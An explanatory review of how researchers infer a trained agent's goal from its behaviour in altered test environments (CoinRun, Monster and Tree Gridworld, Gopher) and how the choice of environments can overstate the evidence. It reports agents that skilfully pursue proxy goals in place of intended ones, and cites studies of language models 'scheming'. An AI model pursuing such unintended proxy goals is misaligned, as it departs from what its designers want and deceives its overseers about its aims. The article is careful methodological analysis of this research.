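# Researcher degrees of freedom in choosing test environments for inferring an agent's goal

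## What a behavioural test of a learned goal is and what it is used to claim

A behavioural test of a learned goal is an experiment in which researchers put a trained AI agent into situations unlike those it trained in and infer from its actions what goal it pursues. Most such tests concern reinforcement learning, in which a program acts in a simulated world, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts toward actions that earn more of it. Training produces a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions based on what the agent observes, stored in the weights of a neural network. Because nobody writes that rule by hand and the weights contain no readable statement of a goal, researchers change the agent's environment and watch what it does. They also choose which changes to make, often after seeing how the agent behaves, and that freedom can make the evidence for a particular goal look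 stronger than it is.

### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known example uses CoinRun, a simple platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to measure how well agents cope with levels they have never seen. A character starts at the far left of the level and a single coin lies at the far right. Between them are obstacles, some of them moving, that kill the character on contact. The coin is the only source of reward, and a level ends when the character dies, when it gets the coin, or after 1,000 time steps. A program generates a practically endless supply of levels with widely varying terrain, but the coin is always at the far right.

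Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 levels of this kind for 200 million time steps, until they reached the coin reliably. They then built a test variant (an altered maze, level or scenario for observing a trained agent) in which the coin sat at a random reachable spot. The agent still dodged enemies and got over obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They took this to suggest that the agent had learned to "move right" rather than to get the coin.

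Getting the coin was the intended goal, the one the designers wanted and rewarded. "Move right" is a proxy goal, meaning one that correlated with reward in training and that the agent may pursue instead. Both goals lead to the same behaviour on the training levels, so even a perfect training score could not be used to determine which one the agent had learned.

A character that runs right will often bump into the coin by accident, so the result should be read carefully. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained their own agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them. A crude script that cycled at random through three rightward moves collected it in 55.50%, so the agent's score alone is weak evidence that it did what its designers wanted. Armstrong and colleagues thought it plausible that the 3.63-point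 difference came from the trained agent's skill at staying alive. They also show a level in which it keeps jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

Langosco and colleagues had made the same kind of allowance differently, by measuring how often an agent that could not see the coin would hit it. Their agent ran past the coin to the end somewhat less often than such an agent would, so it may have had a weak tendency to go toward the coin as well as a strong tendency to go right. The two teams' scores differ considerably, which Armstrong and colleagues attribute to the different baselines. Even in a game this simple, the main result depends on the baseline the researcher chooses.

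### What the word "goal" means here

Langosco and colleagues call this failure goal misgeneralization. The agent still acts capably in a new environment but earns little reward, apparently because it is optimising something other than the reward it was trained on. The term does not cover an agent that simply stops acting capably in a new environment.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, show both outcomes in a single agent, depending on the test variant. The agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order, partly by following an expert bot. When the researchers flipped its view vertically, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a failure of capability. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent navigated the obstacles competently and followed the bot from penalty to penalty, and they describe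 its goal in this case as imitating the demonstration. Unlike Langosco and colleagues, they also require that the agent be able to carry out the intended goal in the test environment, since otherwise the failure may only show that it lacks the skill.

The word "appearing" in the first definition matters because several goals can fit the same behaviour, and none of them needs to correspond to a representation inside the network, let alone a desire. Shah and colleagues count behaviour as consistent with a goal if it can be viewed as performing some task well in a given setting. In another of their examples, they gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues about evaluating expressions with exactly two unknown values, which the model was to ask for before computing the answer. Given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, Gopher asked what 6 was. Shah and colleagues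 attribute to it the goal of querying the user at least once before answering. This fairly summarises what Gopher did in that setting, but implies nothing about what happened inside the model. The best summary may be different in another setting, which is why Shah and colleagues hold that there is "no unique revealed objective".

### Existence, identity and generality

People use tests like the CoinRun one to support at least three kinds of claim. An existence claim is that some agent competently pursues something unintended. An identity claim is that the agent has a particular goal, such as moving right. A generality claim is that agents trained this way usually acquire that goal. Each claim needs different evidence, but the wording in papers often shifts from one to another.

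One agent is enough to support an existence claim. The researcher has to show that the agent kept its skills in the new environment, that it did badly by the intended goal, and that its behaviour was too orderly to be an accident. The CoinRun experiment meets this standard well. Langosco and colleagues grant that other objectives, such as heading for a tall, left-facing wall, could explain the same behaviour, and they say that for their purposes "it is enough to show that a plausible proxy objective exists". The experiment supports the existence claim because it shows that the agent skilfully pursued something that mostly wasn't the coin, but it gives no reason to think that the agent's goal was to move right rather than to reach the wall.

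Anyone making an identity claim has to consider rival goals, meaning different goals that all fit the behaviour seen so far. In the ordinary CoinRun test, "move right", "go to the end wall" and "go to where the coin used to be" would all produce the same run. Telling them apart requires a separating variant, in which two rival goals would produce different behaviour. Langosco and colleagues built one by making the end wall permeable. The agent went through the wall all 114 times it reached it, which is good evidence against "go to the end wall". The result also counts against "go to where the coin used to be", since the coin lay next to that wall in training.

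Yet that last description is the one now widely repeated. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), writing for policymakers in the *International AI Safety Report*, say that the agent ignored the coin and "navigated to its original location instead". This accurately describes the agent's route in the ordinary test, but as an account of its goal, it adopts a rival explanation that the evidence from the permeable wall had already weakened.

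Generality takes the most work of the three to establish. It needs many training runs, including some that differ only in the training seed. The seed is the number that fixes the random elements of a run, so changing it gives a new agent from the same procedure. Generality also needs test environments that nobody selected for making the agent fail. Langosco and colleagues report that their results held across several training seeds, which supports a claim about agents from that exact set-up. They also found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made the failure much rarer, so the claim does not extend far beyond that set-up. Shah and colleagues say that they designed many of their examples to display goal misgeneralization, and that such examples reveal little about how likely it is in practice.

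CoinRun is a partial exception, because the original game already put the coin at the end of the level, so Langosco and colleagues did not have to create the correlation. They did create one in their maze experiment. The standard game places the cheese at random, and they moved it to the upper right corner for training.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 maze agents to seek objects of particular colours and shapes. They then tested every agent on all 276 pairs that 24 objects can form, with 100 episodes per pair, or roughly three million episodes in total. Testing every pair removes the temptation to report only the telling ones. However, each training history produced only one agent, so the study covers variation in training history better than variation between random seeds, and it used only small mazes.

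Some uses of the CoinRun result seem overextended. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on AI governance, calls goal misgeneralization studies the "most direct empirical evidence for spontaneous goal emergence" and gives CoinRun as the classic case. A single game with a relocated coin cannot support a claim about spontaneous emergence, because that is a general claim about what training tends to produce when nobody arranges the outcome, and perhaps also a claim about the inside of the agent.

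### From choosing analyses to choosing environments

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, use the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for choices in design, analysis and reporting that nobody fixed in advance and that can change the conclusion. They showed how such choices can produce a false finding with a real experiment. Students who had listened to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" were, by their birth dates, nearly a year and a half younger than students who had heard a control song, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.040).

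The full account of the same study shows how the researchers got the effect. They had also played a children's song to a third group and left that group out. They had asked about ten further questions and checked the results after roughly every ten participants instead of deciding beforehand when to stop. The effect also depended on adjusting for the age of each student's father; without the adjustment, p rose to 0.33.

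Simmons and colleagues then simulated experiments in which no effect existed. When the researcher could drop one of three conditions, the false positive rate rose from the expected 5% to 12.6%. With four common freedoms combined, it reached 60.7%. They stress that researchers need not be dishonest for this to happen, because ambiguity about the right choice and a wish for a result are enough.

A researcher who tests an agent in several altered levels and reports only those with clear results is doing something close to dropping a condition. *The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) explains why a similar problem can arise even when researchers truthfully say they ran only one test. Write *y* for the data, φ for the choices about how to analyse them, and *T* for the resulting test. A researcher who fixes the choices beforehand computes *T*(*y*; φ). One who looks at the data before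 picking a single sensible analysis computes *T*(*y*; φ(*y*)), so different data would have led to a different, equally sensible test, which might also have favoured the hypothesis. The chance of getting some favourable result is therefore higher than the chance for the one reported test.

Several different results can support a broad hypothesis. Gelman and Loken imagine a study of whether political context affects how Democrats and Republicans do on a mathematics test. An effect only among men would fit the hypothesis, because men might be more ideological, but so would an effect only among women, because women might be more sensitive to context. The researcher sees only one dataset and takes the step that seems obvious, without noticing that there was a choice. Gelman and Loken add that conclusions reached this way may still be true, but the evidence for them is weaker than it looks.

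"The agent has learned a proxy goal" is a hypothesis of this breadth. A researcher might watch a trained CoinRun agent run past several coins, then build levels with the coin far to the left. If the agent runs right, the paper reports that it learned to move right. If the agent had at first turned back for coins a few steps behind it, the obvious next step would have been to build levels with coins at graded distances, and the paper would have reported a preference for nearby coins. In either case, the researcher runs only one test and runs it honestly. With the environment *e* in place of φ, the result is *T*(*y*; *e*(*y*₀)), where *y*₀ is the behaviour the researcher had already seen.

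The analogy is weaker in one respect, which favours people who test agents. The psychologists in Gelman and Loken's examples were choosing among analyses of data they already had, whereas someone with a trained agent can run it in a new level and get fresh data. Letting earlier behaviour suggest the next environment is ordinary good practice. The permeable wall was a fair test, however the idea for it arose, because the agent could have stopped there. The evidence is weaker when the result in a variant decides whether the paper includes that variant, how its runs are counted, or how the goal is worded. After one awkward level, researchers can change "move right" to "move right unless the coin is close", but that level doesn't test the new wording, which was chosen to fit it.

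*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) makes a related complaint about research on language models. It argues that many studies of "scheming", in which a model supposedly pursues hidden aims of its own, rely on elaborate fictional scenarios that seem designed to encourage the unethical behaviour the studies report.

How much this freedom matters depends on the claim. It matters least for a claim that a behaviour can occur. If someone searches fifty levels and finds one in which an agent skilfully goes to the wrong place, the finding stands as long as the behaviour recurs on fresh runs, as it did when Armstrong and colleagues trained their own CoinRun agent. An identity claim is more exposed, because whoever picks the variants also picks which rival goals the test can rule out. A generality claim is the most exposed, because a count of failures in environments chosen to produce them is almost no evidence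 of how often agents fail.

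## Why behaviour leaves the goal open and how further environments can narrow it

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward an agent is pursuing from its behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning produces a policy from a given reward. Researchers mostly use it to learn what human experts, such as drivers, are trying to achieve, but anyone who makes an identity claim about a trained agent faces the same central difficulty, which is that many different rewards make the same behaviour optimal. Even complete knowledge of what the agent does in one environment leaves most of those rewards possible.

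### One environment, many rewards

Suppose an observer knows an environment's states, the actions available in each, and its transition dynamics (the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action). The observer also knows the agent's whole policy π and assumes that it is optimal. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the total discounted reward the agent would collect by taking action *a* in state *s* and following π afterwards. A reward function is consistent with the policy if *Q*(*s*, π(*s*)) ≥ *Q*(*s*, *a*) for every state and action. Each inequality rules out some reward functions, but the set that remains is usually large. It always includes the reward function that is the same everywhere, because under it all actions are equally good.

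*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) divides this ambiguity into two kinds. The first, representational unidentifiability, comes from the way people write rewards down. An agent that values four squares at 1, 2, 3 and 4 behaves in every environment exactly like one that values them at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because subtracting a constant and dividing by a positive number only changes the units. No experiment can distinguish the two agents, but this doesn't matter because they have the same goal.

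Experimental unidentifiability matters more, because it concerns rewards that would lead to different behaviour in some environment. In Amin and Singh's example, an agent in a small maze takes the shortest path to a square *x* from wherever it starts. It may value only *x*, or it may also value another square, *y*, somewhat less and pass through *y* whenever a shortest path to *x* allows it. Both rewards produce the same routes. Moving the walls can reveal that the agent does value *y*, and a further maze shows that it prefers *y* when *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* is at most 4 steps away. Langosco and colleagues use this distinction to explain goal misgeneralization, which can arise when an agent meets situations that separate its goal from the intended one only after training.

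*Q*-values also show exactly what cannot be learned about the reward from a single environment. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the result for an agent that takes better actions more often, though not always. Let Φ be any function that assigns a number to each state, and add Φ(*s*) − βE[Φ(*s*′)] to the reward, where β is the discount factor and *s*′ is the next state. The agent gains Φ for its current state and loses the discounted expected Φ of the next one, so over a whole run the added terms cancel, except for Φ of the starting state, which no action can change. The policy therefore stays the same, and no amount of data from that environment can show whether the reward includes the added term.

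However, these reward terms cancel only under particular transition probabilities. Under different dynamics, different actions can be optimal under the two rewards, which is why further environments help. According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), observing an expert under as few as two sufficiently different dynamics resolves the ambiguity in this setting.

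"Sufficiently different" is a demanding condition. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that what an environment can reveal depends on how its possible paths differ in their features. In the CoinRun training levels, every path that ends at the coin also ends at the far right, beside the end wall, so no number of additional levels like these would show which of the three features matters to the agent.

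### What free choice of environments can recover

Amin and Singh's main result is that an experimenter with enough freedom can eliminate experimental unidentifiability. In their setting, the experimenter keeps the agent's states fixed but can change the transitions between them at will, and sees the agent's optimal policy in each resulting environment.

The experimenter first finds the states that the agent values most and least. They group the states into pairs and give the agent two actions in each state, staying there or moving to the other state in the pair. An agent that stays in *s* must value *s* at least as much as the other state. A single environment can hold all the pairs at once, so each experiment halves the number of candidates for the best state. With *d* states, finding the best state takes about log₂ *d* experiments, and the same procedure finds the worst.

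The experimenter then uses gambles to place every other state on the scale between these two. In each remaining state, one action keeps the agent there for good. The other sends it permanently to the worst state with probability α or to the best with probability 1 − α. The state is worth no more than the gamble's average if the agent takes the gamble, and no less if it stays. The experimenter adjusts α for all the states in parallel, so each experiment halves the uncertainty about every state. The number of experiments grows only with log(*d*/ε), where ε is the permitted error. For 1,024 states and an accuracy of one part in a thousand, the experimenter needs about 30 experiments: ten to find the best state, ten to find the worst and ten rounds of gambles.

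A real maze doesn't allow this much freedom, because no arrangement of walls lets an agent step from one corner to the opposite one. Amin and Singh therefore also consider an experimenter who must choose from a fixed set of environments. The experimenter can at most try all of them, as Brown and Young did with every pair of their 24 objects. When that is impractical, Amin and Singh propose a greedy rule. The experimenter keeps track of the set of rewards consistent with everything observed so far, works out the smallest part of that set that any possible result from each available environment would eliminate, and picks the environment with the largest guaranteed reduction. They prove that the rule is near optimal. If the best possible strategy can guarantee a given reduction with *n* experiments, the greedy rule comes within ε of that reduction with *n* times a logarithmic factor experiments.

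They tested the greedy rule on simulated 10 × 10 mazes in which the experimenter could only place walls. One square was worth 10 to the agent, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. The best of many attempts to infer these values from a single maze was off by more than 5 on at least one square. After 25 mazes, the error was 0.27 with the greedy rule and 0.97 with the better of two methods that drew mazes at random. The greedy rule needed only 16 mazes to reach 0.97.

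Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, obtained a similar result with a different rule. Their expert walks to the nearest of three goal squares while avoiding lava, so repeated demonstrations in one maze never reveal the other two goals. Their algorithm picks the maze in which a policy based on its current beliefs about the reward would fall furthest short of policies optimised for the true reward. It located all three goals from two demonstrations in each of three mazes chosen this way. Three random mazes were not enough, partly because random walls can make a maze unsolvable, in which case the expert's behaviour reveals nothing.

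Choosing environments deliberately doesn't always work better than picking them at random, though. Kleine Buening and colleagues also ran experiments with simulated robots, scoring the inferred rewards from 0 (random behaviour) to 100 (expert behaviour) in environments the algorithm had not used. For a swimming robot, rewards inferred from deliberately chosen environments scored 69, and those inferred from random ones scored 53. For a running robot, the scores were 35 and 40, a difference well within the margin of error. If a set of environments is varied enough, a random selection may already include the informative ones.

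### Where trained policies depart from the theory

Amin and Singh's guarantees assume that the agent behaves optimally in every environment, including those it has never seen. They also assume that the agent has a single, fixed reward and that the observer uses every result. Trained policies violate the assumptions about the agent, and researchers can easily leave out results.

A trained policy applies a rule shaped by its training levels rather than working out a new optimal plan for each level. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a game where it earned reward only by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, and in the test there were twice as many keys as chests. In the test, the agent went out of its way to gather all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. It also sometimes spent the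 rest of an episode trying to reach the corner of the screen, where the game displayed the keys it already held. An observer who assumed this behaviour was optimal would have to infer a reward for approaching the display. A much more natural explanation is that the agent mistook the display for keys it could collect, but accepting it requires giving up the assumption of optimality.

The assumption of a single fixed reward can fail without an obvious sign. Suppose an agent chooses *s* over *s*′ in one environment and *s*′ over *s* in another where the same trade-off arises. The only rewards consistent with both choices value the two states equally, so a researcher using this method would conclude that the agent is indifferent between them, even though its policy may respond strongly to each state in different surroundings. Ordinary training doesn't force a network to trade off coins against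 distance at the same rate in every level.

Omitting results does more harm with a policy of this kind than with an ideal agent. If the theory's assumptions hold, leaving out an experiment only makes the conclusion less precise, because more rewards remain possible but the true one is still among them. If the assumptions fail, the omitted experiment may be the one that would have shown that no single reward fits, in which case the researcher is left with a goal that the full results contradict.

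### Goals and mistakes

An agent that runs past a coin may be pursuing something else, or it may be pursuing the coin badly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that nobody can tell which from behaviour alone. They write about people, whose choices contain many systematic errors, but the core of the argument applies to any policy. They divide a policy into a reward *R* and a planner *p*, which turns the reward into behaviour, well or badly. A pair (*p*, *R*) is compatible with a policy π if *p*(*R*) = π. Whatever the policy, any reward can be part of a compatible pair, because there is a planner that produces π regardless of the reward. Further environments don't solve this, because a planner can make mistakes in them too.

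Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out absurd pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and they find that some absurd pairs are among the simplest. One combines a reward of zero everywhere with a planner that always produces π. Another gives a reward of 1 for whatever action π takes and has a planner that chooses the action with the largest immediate reward. Adding a few lines to a program for π is enough to build either pair. No compatible pair can be much simpler than π, since applying *p* to *R* produces π.

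Simplicity also fails to distinguish a sensible planner and reward (*p*, *R*) from the reversed pair (−*p*, −*R*), in which the agent has the opposite reward and a planner that treats every reward as its opposite. The two reversals cancel, so both pairs produce the same behaviour, and describing the reversals takes almost no extra code. For example, the CoinRun agent could be skilfully going right, or it could want to avoid the right and be perversely bad at it.

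Armstrong and Mindermann argue but do not prove that the explanations people find reasonable are considerably more complex than the absurd ones. They base this partly on how detailed human biases are. For example, an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This claim may be less true of a small maze agent. But the mirror-image result does not depend on it, and is enough to show that simplicity alone cannot identify an agent's goal.

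To infer a goal from behaviour, researchers rely on an assumption about the agent's competence that comes from outside the data. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative and point out that people rely on them whenever they judge what others want. Langosco and colleagues build one into their formal definition of goal misgeneralization, which asks whether a path is more probable if it came from an agent pursuing some reward or from a "device", a fixed rule with no goal. They tested the definition on paths generated in a 20 × 20 grid, treating each accessible square as a possible goal and allowing for random errors. Paths that led reliably to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent, while paths that mostly wandered at random had a probability of 0.07. The calculation gives sensible answers because the researchers supplied both a list of possible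 goals and a model of how an agent makes mistakes.

### Limits on predicting the next environment

Even an observer who assumes an agent is competent may be unable to predict what it will do in a new environment. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, consider an agent that chooses whatever its internal causal model predicts will be best. In their example, a medical system chooses between treatments A and B for patients whose blood pressure varies. They construct two causal models that agree on everything the observer can record in training. In the new environment, a second drug fixes every patient's blood pressure at one level. Under one model, A then succeeds in 80% of cases and B in 20%, while under the other, A succeeds in 40% and B in 80%. The observer cannot tell which model the system has learned, and so cannot predict which treatment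 it will choose.

Bellot and colleagues turn this into bounds on the "preference gap", the difference in expected utility that the agent's model assigns to two decisions, on a scale from −1 to 1. The observer can rule out a decision only if the gap in favour of some alternative is certain to be above zero. In the medical example, the gap in favour of A could be as low as −0.4 and the gap in favour of B as low as −0.8, so the observer can rule out neither treatment. Observing the agent in additional environments tightens these bounds. If the agent learns that something has changed but nobody specifies how, the observer cannot rule out any decision.

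These figures assume that the observer knows what the agent is trying to maximise. Bellot and colleagues also consider an agent that has learned a proxy. If the proxy indicates success in at least 90% of the cases where the recorded outcome is good, the lowest possible gaps fall to −0.64 and −0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the proxy relates to the outcome, both fall to −1, and the training data become useless for prediction. This is a problem for anyone testing for a proxy goal, because the relation between the proxy and the reward is what they want to discover.

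Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define the underlying problem precisely. A training environment has "goal-environment ambiguity" between two goals if both have the same set of optimal policies under every condition used in training. In one of their examples, a system learns to judge computer code from a human engineer's labels. As long as the engineer makes no mistakes, "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would say" have the same optimal policies. They differ only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. Friedl and colleagues prove that if a training method doesn't favour some agents over others among those that do well in such an environment, it may produce one that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere. The theorem shows that this can happen but gives no estimate of how often it does.

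Their definition also helps in choosing test variants. A variant can separate two goals only if the goals have different optimal policies there. Even then, the two sets of policies may overlap, and a run that is optimal under both goals doesn't show which one the agent has. For example, a character running right will collect a coin that lies directly in its path, whether or not the coin is its goal.

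Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) go further in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, denying that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. Part of their argument is that one can always add another condition to the description of a goal. A mouse that runs to some cheese may want that particular piece or any piece, and it may want to eat it now or keep it for later. They also criticise measures that score an agent by how well one can predict its actions by assuming that it is optimising a goal. In a maze without cheese, every path is equally good for a mouse that wants cheese, so aimless wandering counts as optimal. They conclude that such a measurement describes how well a modelling framework fits a system, though they accept that it may still be useful in practice.

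Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the list of candidate goals always comes from the researcher, but their objection is weaker against comparisons between goals on the list. If two descriptions predict the same behaviour in every environment that anyone could build, testers can ignore the difference between them, as with Amin and Singh's difference in units. If the predictions differ in some environment, a researcher can try to build it. An identity claim is therefore best stated as a comparison, such as "the agent goes right, as opposed to seeking the coin or the wall".

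### Three goals and four variants

In CoinRun, which goals a researcher can rule out depends on which variants they test. The table below compares three rival goals: getting the coin, going as far right as possible, and going to the end wall and staying there. It assumes that the agent is competent and that a coin on a side ledge is too far off the usual route for the character to hit by accident.

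| Variant | "Get the coin" | "Go right" | "Go to the end wall" | Pairs separated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin beside a solid end wall, as in training | Runs to the end | Runs to the end | Runs to the end | None |
| Coin on an early side ledge, solid end wall | Goes to the ledge | Runs to the end | Runs to the end | Coin and right; coin and wall |
| No coin, permeable end wall | No prediction | Goes through the wall | Stops at the wall | Right and wall |
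| Coin far beyond a permeable end wall | Goes through the wall | Goes through the wall | Stops at the wall | Coin and wall; right and wall |

No single variant in the table separates all three pairs. The side-ledge variant does so when combined with either permeable-wall variant, but the two permeable-wall variants together do not, because an agent looking for coins could go through the wall in both. A researcher who favoured "go right" would then count two fits (results that match a stated goal's predictions) without having tested whether the coin would draw the agent away.

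Langosco and colleagues ran both kinds of test that the comparison needs. The agent generally ran past the randomly placed coins, and it went through the permeable wall all 114 times. If those 114 runs were independent, the true rate of stopping at the wall is unlikely to be above about 2.6%. Together, the results favour "go right" over both of its rivals in the table. Repeating the wall test 114 times makes the comparison with "go to the end wall" very secure, but it doesn't distinguish "go right" from "get as far as possible from the start" or from a simple habit of pressing the right-hand key, since both also predict that the agent will go through the wall.

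The permeable wall also revealed a mismatch between the network's actor, which chooses actions, and its critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come and helps train the actor. In a typical run, the critic's estimate peaked when the character was just to the left of the wall, where the coin usually lay in training, but the actor kept going. In a separate check on 950 images from CoinRun levels, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor had learned "move right" as its proxy and the critic "move to the wall".

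Anyone who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would therefore have chosen the goal that the agent's behaviour contradicts. It may be better to treat the critic's output as a forecast of reward than as a second goal. In training, the reward came soon after the agent reached the wall, so a high estimate there was accurate.

The permeable wall is the kind of test that Amin and Singh's greedy rule is meant to find. Either result would have counted against one of the remaining goals, and researchers could not have separated those goals without the freedom to alter the level. Researchers following the rule choose a maze for the rewards that any result there would rule out, and they keep the result whatever it is. The freedom to alter levels produces misleading evidence when researchers choose variants because a favoured goal is likely to fit, or report only the variants where it did.

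## The choices made in building a test environment

The permeable wall in CoinRun was one of many possible designs for a test environment. To build one, a researcher decides which feature to change, how to lay out the objects, how many to include, how fast things move and how long an episode lasts. Later, the researcher decides which trained agent to study, which episodes to leave out, how to word the goal, when to stop revising and what to show readers. A paper normally describes the final version, so readers seldom learn what the researchers tried first.

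The examples in *Goal Misgeneralization* are a partial exception. Kaufmann, in *All of Maximilian Kaufmann's Comments + Replies*, asked how hard they had been to find and whether the results took much "coaxing". Rohin Shah, the paper's first author, replied from memory and warned that some details were probably wrong. He described the search behind four examples that the team built, one of which they never published, and mentioned two more that they came across.

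### Which feature to change

One of the four is Monster Gridworld, a game on a 14 × 14 grid that starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples. The agent gains 1 point for each apple and loses 1 point for colliding with a monster, unless it is carrying a shield, in which case the collision destroys both the monster and the shield. Shields earn no points, so the best policy is to concentrate on shields while there are monsters and on apples once there are none.

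Shah and colleagues changed the episode length, training agents on 25-step episodes, when monsters are almost always present, and testing them on 200-step episodes. In the long episodes, the agents often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields, and they collected fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes.

Shah recalled that the team knew from the beginning that they wanted to show an agent that needs shields in training and keeps collecting them when it should turn to apples. This hypothesis determined which feature they changed, as is normal in experiments. But a longer episode changes more than one thing. The monsters disappear, and the agent may also collect more shields than it ever held in training, which it can see because its observations include its shield count. A short episode that began without monsters would have tested the effect of their absence more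 directly.

Researchers can also change features without meaning to. In *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, an early report of the CoinRun experiment, jbkjr and Langosco (2021) analysed an agent from an earlier study of how agents' neural networks work. Jacob Hilton, a co-author of that study, commented that the agent was trained on the original version of CoinRun, while the levels with moved coins came from a later version that looks slightly different. The test therefore differed more from the agent's training than jbkjr and Langosco may have realised. Maze tests with coloured shapes show that such visual details can matter.

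When a feature can take many values, researchers can test the whole range instead of picking one. Shah and colleagues did this when they repeated the CoinRun experiment with ten training seeds. They varied how far from the end of the level the coin could lie, in steps of 10% of the level's length, in both training and testing. Agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level also went for coins elsewhere. The full set of combinations shows where the failure begins, which a single test position would not.

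### Layout, density and speed

Monster Gridworld did not work at first. According to Shah, agents in an early version ran around the grid to avoid the monsters instead of picking up shields, so the team made the monsters faster than the agent. In the published version, each monster has a 20% chance of moving twice in a turn. In another early version, the agents never learned to plan paths well and seemed to wander. Shah did not remember exactly why, but suggested that the apples and shields may have been so densely packed that planning helped little. In that case, the team probably solved the problem with fewer objects or a larger grid.

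The team originally meant Tree Gridworld to show the same preference for shields in an agent that never stops learning and whose environment never resets. Shah recalled that they could not find a learning algorithm that worked, and the agent typically did not even learn to collect shields. After quite a while, they removed the shields and found that the simpler game showed a similar problem.

In the simpler game, the agent earns 1 point for each tree it chops down on a 10 × 10 grid that holds at most ten trees. New trees appear more slowly when fewer remain. With *n* trees standing, the chance of a new tree at each step is 0.3 × log(1 + *n*)/log(11), with a minimum of one in a million. The chance is about 29% with nine trees, about 9% with one and one in a million with none. As the agents got better at chopping, they usually cleared the grid completely and then earned almost nothing for a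 long time. Eventually they learned to leave enough trees standing.

How bad the failure looks depends partly on the one-in-a-million minimum, which the researchers chose. When they set it to zero, the agent still cut down every tree and could never recover. With a much higher minimum, the same overcutting would have done the agent little harm, and few people would have found the example striking.

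The Gopher example with arithmetic expressions needed hardly any of this. Shah recalled starting from the idea that a model might learn to value gathering information for its own sake if a task always required it. The team turned this idea into the expressions task, which "worked immediately", though they made the task easier by keeping all values between −9 and 9. They then tested the model on 100 randomly generated prompts for each number of unknowns from zero to three. It asked sensible questions when there were one or three unknowns and needless ones when there were none. Using random prompts and a full range of unknowns left the team little room to select flattering cases.

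### Which agents and which episodes

The failure in Monster Gridworld also depends on which agents the researchers study. It appears in agents trained on 25-step episodes but is gone by 100 steps, since agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost identically to those trained on 200. Shah and colleagues report all three lengths, so readers can see how narrow the effect is. For each length, they trained agents from ten seeds, discarded the best and worst performers, and ran the other eight on 100 episodes each. Removing one agent from each end doesn't obviously favour either goal, but the discarded fifth are the agents most likely to show how much the result varies between seeds, which matters for judging how common the failure is.

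Because the agent in Tree Gridworld keeps learning, Shah and colleagues had to choose when to infer its goal. They attribute the goal of chopping trees as fast as possible to the agent at its first peak of reward, just before the trees ran out. If they had looked much later, they would have found an agent that did what they intended. A sceptic could say that the early agent lacked knowledge rather than having the wrong goal, because it hadn't yet learned how slowly a bare grid recovers. They reply in effect that everything the agent had experienced so far rewarded faster chopping, so both fast and sustainable chopping fitted its training. Both explanations fit the same run, and the choice between them depends on how much an agent must know before its behaviour reveals a goal.

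The CoinRun result is safer in this respect. jbkjr and Langosco also tested the agent from the earlier study on their levels with moved coins, and it ignored the coin and ran to the end, as their own agent did. Other people had trained that agent for another purpose, so nobody could have picked it for its tendency to fail.

Leaving out episodes is sometimes justified. In a maze test of whether an agent follows colour or shape, Langosco and colleagues excluded episodes in which the agent had to pass through one object to reach the other. The layout determines the outcome of such an episode, so the outcome is little evidence of preference, and a researcher can apply the rule without knowing what the agent did. Using only mazes in which the routes to two possible goals diverge is justified for the same reasons. Excluding episodes because the agent got stuck would be riskier, since getting stuck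 is part of its behaviour. Brown and Young avoid this problem by counting "reached neither object within 200 steps" as a third outcome.

### How to word the goal

After the runs, the researcher still has to describe what the agent was pursuing. In Keys and Chests, the game in which only opening chests earns reward, Langosco and colleagues describe the agent's goal as "collect as many keys as possible, while sometimes visiting chests". The first half is a clear prediction, but the second is vague, because "sometimes" fits an agent that opens one chest in ten as well as one that opens nine in ten.

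Matthew Barnett, whom Langosco and colleagues credit with the idea for the game, had predicted only the first half in 2019. He expected a misaligned agent to gather many keys while opening few or no chests, and suggested comparing it with two scripted agents, one best at collecting keys and the other best at opening chests. This comparison would show how far the trained agent is from each goal, which the word "sometimes" does not show.

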